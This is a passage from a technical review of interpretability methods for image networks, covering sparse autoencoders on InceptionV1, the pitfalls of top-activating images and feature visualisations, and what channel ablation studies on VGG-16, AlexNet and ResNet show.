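Gorton sampled channel values from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and barely activate the layer. The autoencoder for mixed3b, the layer with the curve channels, had eight times as many features as inputs. To see what each feature responds to, Gorton examined feature visualisations and photographs from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong. For curves, Gorton also used synthetic drawings with a range of orientations and radii.

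Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve channels. Others responded to curves at orientations that had no dedicated channel. Examining the channels one by one would have missed these detectors, although the layer contained the information.

The autoencoder also split some polysemantic channels into separate features. Channel 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, contributed mainly to three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stricter penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the network treats the two curves separately, because a stricter penalty also changes which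 features the autoencoder learns.

A channel in conv2d1 that earlier researchers could not classify turned out to contribute to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex line patterns. In mixed3b, a channel for object boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. Gorton calls the paper a very early report, presents these cases as examples rather than a systematic test, and doesn't say how many features in a layer are this easy to interpret.

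InceptionV1's middle layers consist of branches with different filter sizes. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the channels from 5 by 5 filters. This assumed that the branch could be studied on its own, but an autoencoder later trained on the whole layer found no feature that lay entirely in that branch. Even the most concentrated features, which include curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight there. The original features are still valid, but looking at a single branch misses others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of features spread over several layers.

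### Objections to autoencoders

Hesse and colleagues object that an autoencoder only approximates the network. The next layer may depend on what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. One reply is to keep the error as an extra term, so that the features and the error add up to the exact channel values. This preserves the network's behaviour but leaves part of it unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that 39% of the measured influence in an 18-layer language model still passed through such error terms, although they used a more elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder. Comparable measurements for convolutional networks would be useful.

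A small error doesn't guarantee the right features either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own channel, while the other two share one with opposite signs:

channel 1 = 0.5

channel 2 = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2

The autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce both channel values exactly, but they make the second feature, which is actually the strongest, seem weaker than the first, and they make the third seem absent.

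Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified autoencoder, without a bias or a penalty, is certain to recover the true features only if these are so rare that two almost never occur together. As a remedy, they give less weight to the more polysemantic channels when calculating the error, and they report that this makes the features more interpretable. Their proof assumes particular arrangements of the feature directions, so it doesn't show how badly an autoencoder does on a real layer. Still, ordinary photographs contain many objects and textures at once, so edges and colours seem unlikely to be rare enough for guaranteed recovery.

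Features may also depend on the autoencoder as much as on the network. Shi and colleagues describe studies of language models in which a feature from a small autoencoder splits into several in a larger one, and retraining from a different random start changes the features. The fur boundary may be an example of such splitting, since a larger autoencoder might divide it further by length of fur, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. The best reply is that some groups of features are stable even when the individual directions aren't. If so, the space that a group of features covers is more trustworthy than any one feature in it.

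This also bears on the missing curve detectors. Curves come in every orientation, and a set of separate directions can only approximate that continuous range, so one could always add another detector between two existing ones. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Spectral Superposition* that some features share channels because they are related, as the days of the week are. An autoencoder returns a list of separate features and discards the arrangement that connects them. The new curve features may therefore be finer steps along a range that the old curve channels already covered, in which case "missing" is a little too strong. However, some channels that were uninterpretable on their own turned out to contribute to interpretable features, which counts against this interpretation, though Gorton doesn't say how much those channels add to the new curve detectors.

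Many evaluations would score an autoencoder that had learned very little almost as high as a fully trained one. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, a language model used a description of each feature to predict when it would be active. Autoencoders with frozen random directions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Tests that edit a few features and check for a specific change in behaviour can distinguish the two much better. Gorton's synthetic curves are also a more demanding test than a description, because they show how a feature responds across orientations and radii, but the study does not compare its features with random directions.

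Work on image networks has started to use autoencoders to measure superposition itself. Bereska and colleagues calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i · ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, or two features per channel in a layer with two channels. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

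They used it to test the idea that superposition makes networks easy to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image. If so, training a network to resist such changes should reduce superposition. In experiments that included small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18, the effective number of features sometimes fell and sometimes rose. It tended to rise on simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a study of ResNet-18 in which an autoencoder could reconstruct more resistant networks more easily. The researchers in that study took this as a sign of less superposition. The two studies measure different things, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder has recovered the features.

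## What top images and ablation show about a single channel

Researchers usually label a channel by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, and they often support the label by removing the channel and measuring how much worse the network performs. The top images can make almost any channel look more interpretable than it is.

### What the strongest responses leave out

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 photographs contain a dog. Before the ReLU, a channel's response averages 3 for the dog photographs and 0 for the others. In both groups, the responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows which photographs produce responses above different levels.

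| Level | Dog photographs above it | Other photographs above it | Share that show dogs | Share of all dogs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 4 | 159 | 3 | 98% | 16% |
| 3 | 500 | 134 | 79% | 50% |
| 2 | 841 | 2,252 | 27% | 84% |

At the threshold where the channel detects 84% of the dogs, nearly three in four of the images it responds to do not show dogs. Dogs are rare in this collection, so even a small fraction of the other photographs outnumbers them. The nine strongest images would almost certainly all show dogs, which would make the channel look like a perfect dog detector.

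Top images can also hide a second kind of object that a channel responds to. If a channel's response reaches 10 for clocks and 7 for cauliflowers, the top nine images from a collection with plenty of clocks will all show clocks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the same risk for feature visualisations, which may miss features that reach only 70% of the maximum.

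Fong and Vedaldi looked at the whole range instead. For each concept, they took the best single channel and computed its IoU separately for every image that contains the concept. The IoU was zero on many images, often because no position passed the channel's 0.5% cut-off. An IoU pooled over all images hides these misses. For the concept "dog", for example, a few large dogs that the channel marks well can outweigh many small ones that it misses.

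They then left out the images with zero IoU, sorted the rest by IoU, and showed one image from each tenth of the range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the regions marked by a weighted combination of conv5 channels were informative in most of the images, even in the lowest tenth. The regions marked by the best single channel became interpretable only in the higher tenths. Leaving out the zeros makes the single channel look better, since the images it missed completely aren't shown. However, a channel with zero overlap may still have responded to the dog at a level below the cut-off.

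### Whether people can predict a response

If top images explain a channel, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new photograph. Borowski and colleagues tested this for channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with top-activating photographs. When they saw only one image instead of a full set, these figures fell to 65% and 73%.

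Only 10 people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, but the second replicated the main result. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels picked for being easy to interpret weren't significantly easier than random ones, so the high scores don't come from selecting easy channels.

The task was easy, though, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. The top-activating photographs came from the same extreme as the correct answer, which gave them an advantage over feature visualisations. As in the experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants could also succeed by matching objects, without knowing what the channel responds to.

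*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) removed this shortcut by showing two copies of the same photograph. In one copy, a square covered the part whose loss reduced the channel's response most, and in the other it covered a part whose loss left the response as high as possible. The 323 crowd workers had to pick the copy with the stronger response. The table compares the two tasks. Guessing would be right half the time in either task.

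| Images shown as a guide | Two different photographs | Two covered copies of one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

On the second task, seeing images that activated the channel raised accuracy by only 6 or 7 points. Two simple rules that ignore these images, keeping the main object visible and covering the area with less contrast, reached 63%. The two first authors, who designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

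The square may explain some of the mistakes. It had a fixed size and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, and people tended to do better when the effects of its two positions differed more. Even so, labeling a channel "dog's head" implies that we know which part of a photograph matters, and people who had seen the top images were only slightly better at finding that part than people who relied on common sense.

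*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as one might expect because a network with more channels has less need for superposition. The study used more than 1,900 participants and 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

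Participants who saw top-activating photographs scored about 80% for every network on the task with two different photographs. Network size and the amount of data made no practical difference, and scores were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet. Colin and colleagues later got similar scores for single channels.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues report that scores fall sharply when the new photographs have less extreme activations. The scores are also weak evidence about superposition, because a channel with two meanings can score well if both appear among the images shown as a guide. The study does show that making networks larger hasn't made their channels easier to label from top images.

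### Feature visualisations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualisation produces images that don't look like photographs, and a network may process the two differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a unit's visualisation is unrelated to its response to photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit. Let F be the response of a unit that detects feathers, and D that of a unit that detects doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. The circuit amounts to

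B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Here k is a very large number, so either B or C is always zero. The table uses k = 100.

| Input | F | D | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised image of a doughnut | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Unit A responds to feathers in photographs but not to doughnuts. Feature visualisation, however, starts from noise, which the classifier doesn't label as a photograph, so the optimisation follows D and produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to scramble the visualisations of the entire last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

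Their second method works without a classifier. They added an extra filter to each of the 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the filter stayed inactive on natural images. Feature visualisation pushes activations far beyond the natural range, which activates the extra filters. All 512 channels then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

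Ordinary networks don't contain such devices, though somebody could add them to deceive an auditor. The constructions prove only that a visualisation can be completely wrong without affecting accuracy. For unmanipulated networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared which units different images activate across the layers. If a visualisation of a cat unit captures the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that visualisations activated largely different units from photographs.

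They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong, since participants in the earlier experiment used visualisations to predict responses to photographs with 82% accuracy. But the finding is a good reason to check any label based on a visualisation against photographs, including ones that produce moderate responses.

### Removing channels from a scene classifier

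Even a correct description of what activates a channel doesn't show whether the network uses that channel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tested this in a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers set some of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, a task where guessing would score 50%. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of them on new images.

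The table shows the results for ski resorts. The last column gives how much of the network's lead over guessing was left.

| Channels set to zero | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Lead over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 100% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | 45% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 11% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 88% |

Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to ski resorts and perhaps a few similar scenes. The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important channels left accuracy on that class at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points on average.

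Network dissection labels the four most important channels for ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose these channels by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their labels, so the fact that the labels fit ski resorts is good evidence that they are at least roughly right. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a page for a university course, add that removing the snow channel alone lowers accuracy for ski resorts by 9–10%. That is a large effect for one channel out of 512, but the network keeps most of its ability to recognise ski resorts.

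An accuracy near 50% may overstate how much information is lost. If the removal lowers the "ski resort" score on every photograph, the network may stop giving that answer, even if photographs of ski resorts still get a higher "ski resort" score than those of other scenes.

### Overall accuracy and damage to single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, came to a more sceptical conclusion. They measured how strongly each channel favours one class:

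selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's average activation for its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A channel that averages 6 for waterfalls and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The measure is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

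Morcos and colleagues then set each channel to zero and measured how much worse the network performed overall. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less harm. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, may be misleading.

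A channel can have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. A snow channel responds to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages, so it may be only weakly selective for any one of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

Overall performance also hides damage to single classes. If removing a channel lowers accuracy on one of 365 classes by 50 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 50/365 = 0.14 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked for such cases in AlexNet and ResNet-18. When they removed a "bed" channel from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered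 accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10%.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. If removing a channel changes whether the network is right on 10 of the 200 test photographs per class, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 photographs, which is 1.6 percentage points. Even if the channel had no special role, the largest loss among 365 such classes would typically be about three standard deviations, or nearly 5 points, which is far smaller than losses of 23% or 50%.

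Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that addresses this problem. To remove a random direction instead of a channel, they rotated the layer at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the layer back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing a channel did. Removing the five channels most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of channels made almost no difference.

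Selectivity predicted damage to the worst-hit class better than it predicted overall damage, but it is less clear how much better. Zhou and colleagues call it a reasonably good predictor. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the correlation as significant but weak and notes that many highly selective channels were unimportant. The correlation's magnitude was about 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Both groups agree that removing a single channel, selective or not, rarely affects overall accuracy much.

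Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a channel's responses predict which class is hurt most by ablating it. They measured each channel's IoU with every concept on the network dissection list, then trained a simple classifier on these scores, using channels from three copies of AlexNet. On channels from two other copies, it predicted the correct class 38.7% of the time, out of 365 possible classes. This is strong evidence that a channel's responses are related to its use, though the classifier was wrong for most channels and used all the scores, not just the top label.

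### How ablation misleads in both directions

Removing a channel may do little damage because another contains the same information, as with channels 17 and 203 in the first section. Suppose two channels both give 1 for a dog, and the next layer detects a dog if their sum is above 0.5. Removing only one leaves a sum of 1, so the network still detects the dog and that channel seems irrelevant, even though removing both would make the network miss every dog.

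*Dropout* switches off random channels during training, which encourages a network not to depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could achieve this by copying the same information into several channels, in which case it would tolerate losing some of the copies but not all of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing any single channel in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Network dissection could also label fewer of the channels, so dropout probably spread information across channels as well as copying it.

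Conversely, a large effect can be an artefact of the value that replaces the channel. For input channels that are almost always active, the average seemed a safer replacement than zero. But when Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the averages did significantly more damage than using zero. This is probably because many channels are inactive most of the time. If a channel is 10 at 5% of positions and 0 everywhere else, zero is the correct value at 95% of positions, but the channel never takes its average value of 0.5.

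A channel with several meanings can also seem to have a role it doesn't have. Suppose a channel labelled "bed" also responds to striped awnings, and removing it makes the network worse at recognising street markets. A researcher who trusts the label may conclude that the network looks for beds in markets, when the channel helps because it responds to awnings.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it needed to learn selective channels. The paper suggests that reliance on ablating single units may explain why studies of selectivity disagree. One such study found that removing channels strongly tuned to an orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that instead penalise class selectivity during training and measure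 how well the resulting networks perform. These experiments also cast doubt on the importance of class selectivity, but they too concern classes rather than features such as snow.

### What a stronger test would add

A better ablation study would compare a channel with similar channels that have different labels. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights predicted both the overall damage from removing it and the damage to the worst-hit class, so removing a channel may do a lot of damage simply because its weights are large. To test the "bed" channel, one could remove other channels from the same layer with similar weights and average activations. If removing the "bed" channel lowered bedroom accuracy by 15 points, that would support the label if removing one of the others lowered it by an average of 1 point, but the label would explain very little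 of the loss if that average were 12.

The replacement values should also be values the channel normally takes. For example, one could replace the channel's map for a bedroom with its map for a similar room without a bed. The channel would then stay within its normal range, though the combination of channel values might be unusual because other channels would still respond to the bed. As with correlated input channels, one would have to replace copies of a channel together.

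A third improvement is to remove a concept's direction as well as its best channel. Let x be the list of channel values at one position, r the direction for reading the concept and w the direction along which the network writes it, scaled so that r · w = 1. Removing the concept gives

x′ = x − (r · x) w

In the earlier example with an amount a of dog and an amount b of grass, x = (a, a + b), r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Setting channel 1 to zero left the dog's contribution in channel 2, but the formula gives (a, a + b) − a · (1, 1) = (0, b), which leaves only the grass. If removing the direction did much more damage to recognition of a class than removing the channel, the channel would be only part of what the network uses for that class. The random directions of Zhou and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because they aren't fitted to any concept.

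Researchers can also change the image instead of the channel. An *adversarial attack* makes tiny changes to an image that cause the network to misclassify it. The VGG-16 study examined an image of a ski resort that the network mistook for a bedroom after such an attack. The attack had lowered the peak responses of the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of channels for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the true class and the false one. Unlike ablation, this test sets no channel to an artificial value, although the attacked images are themselves unusual.

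The same study also labeled channels first and then tested the effect of changing them, using a network that generates pictures of churches, so that the effect is visible in the output. Setting to zero the 20 channels in one layer that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and parts that the trees had hidden came into view. Switching on the 20 channels that best matched doors often added a door where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The labels thus predicted the effect of switching the channels off or on, but the effect of the door channels depended on the rest of the picture, and nearly half of the tree pixels remained without the 20 best tree channels.
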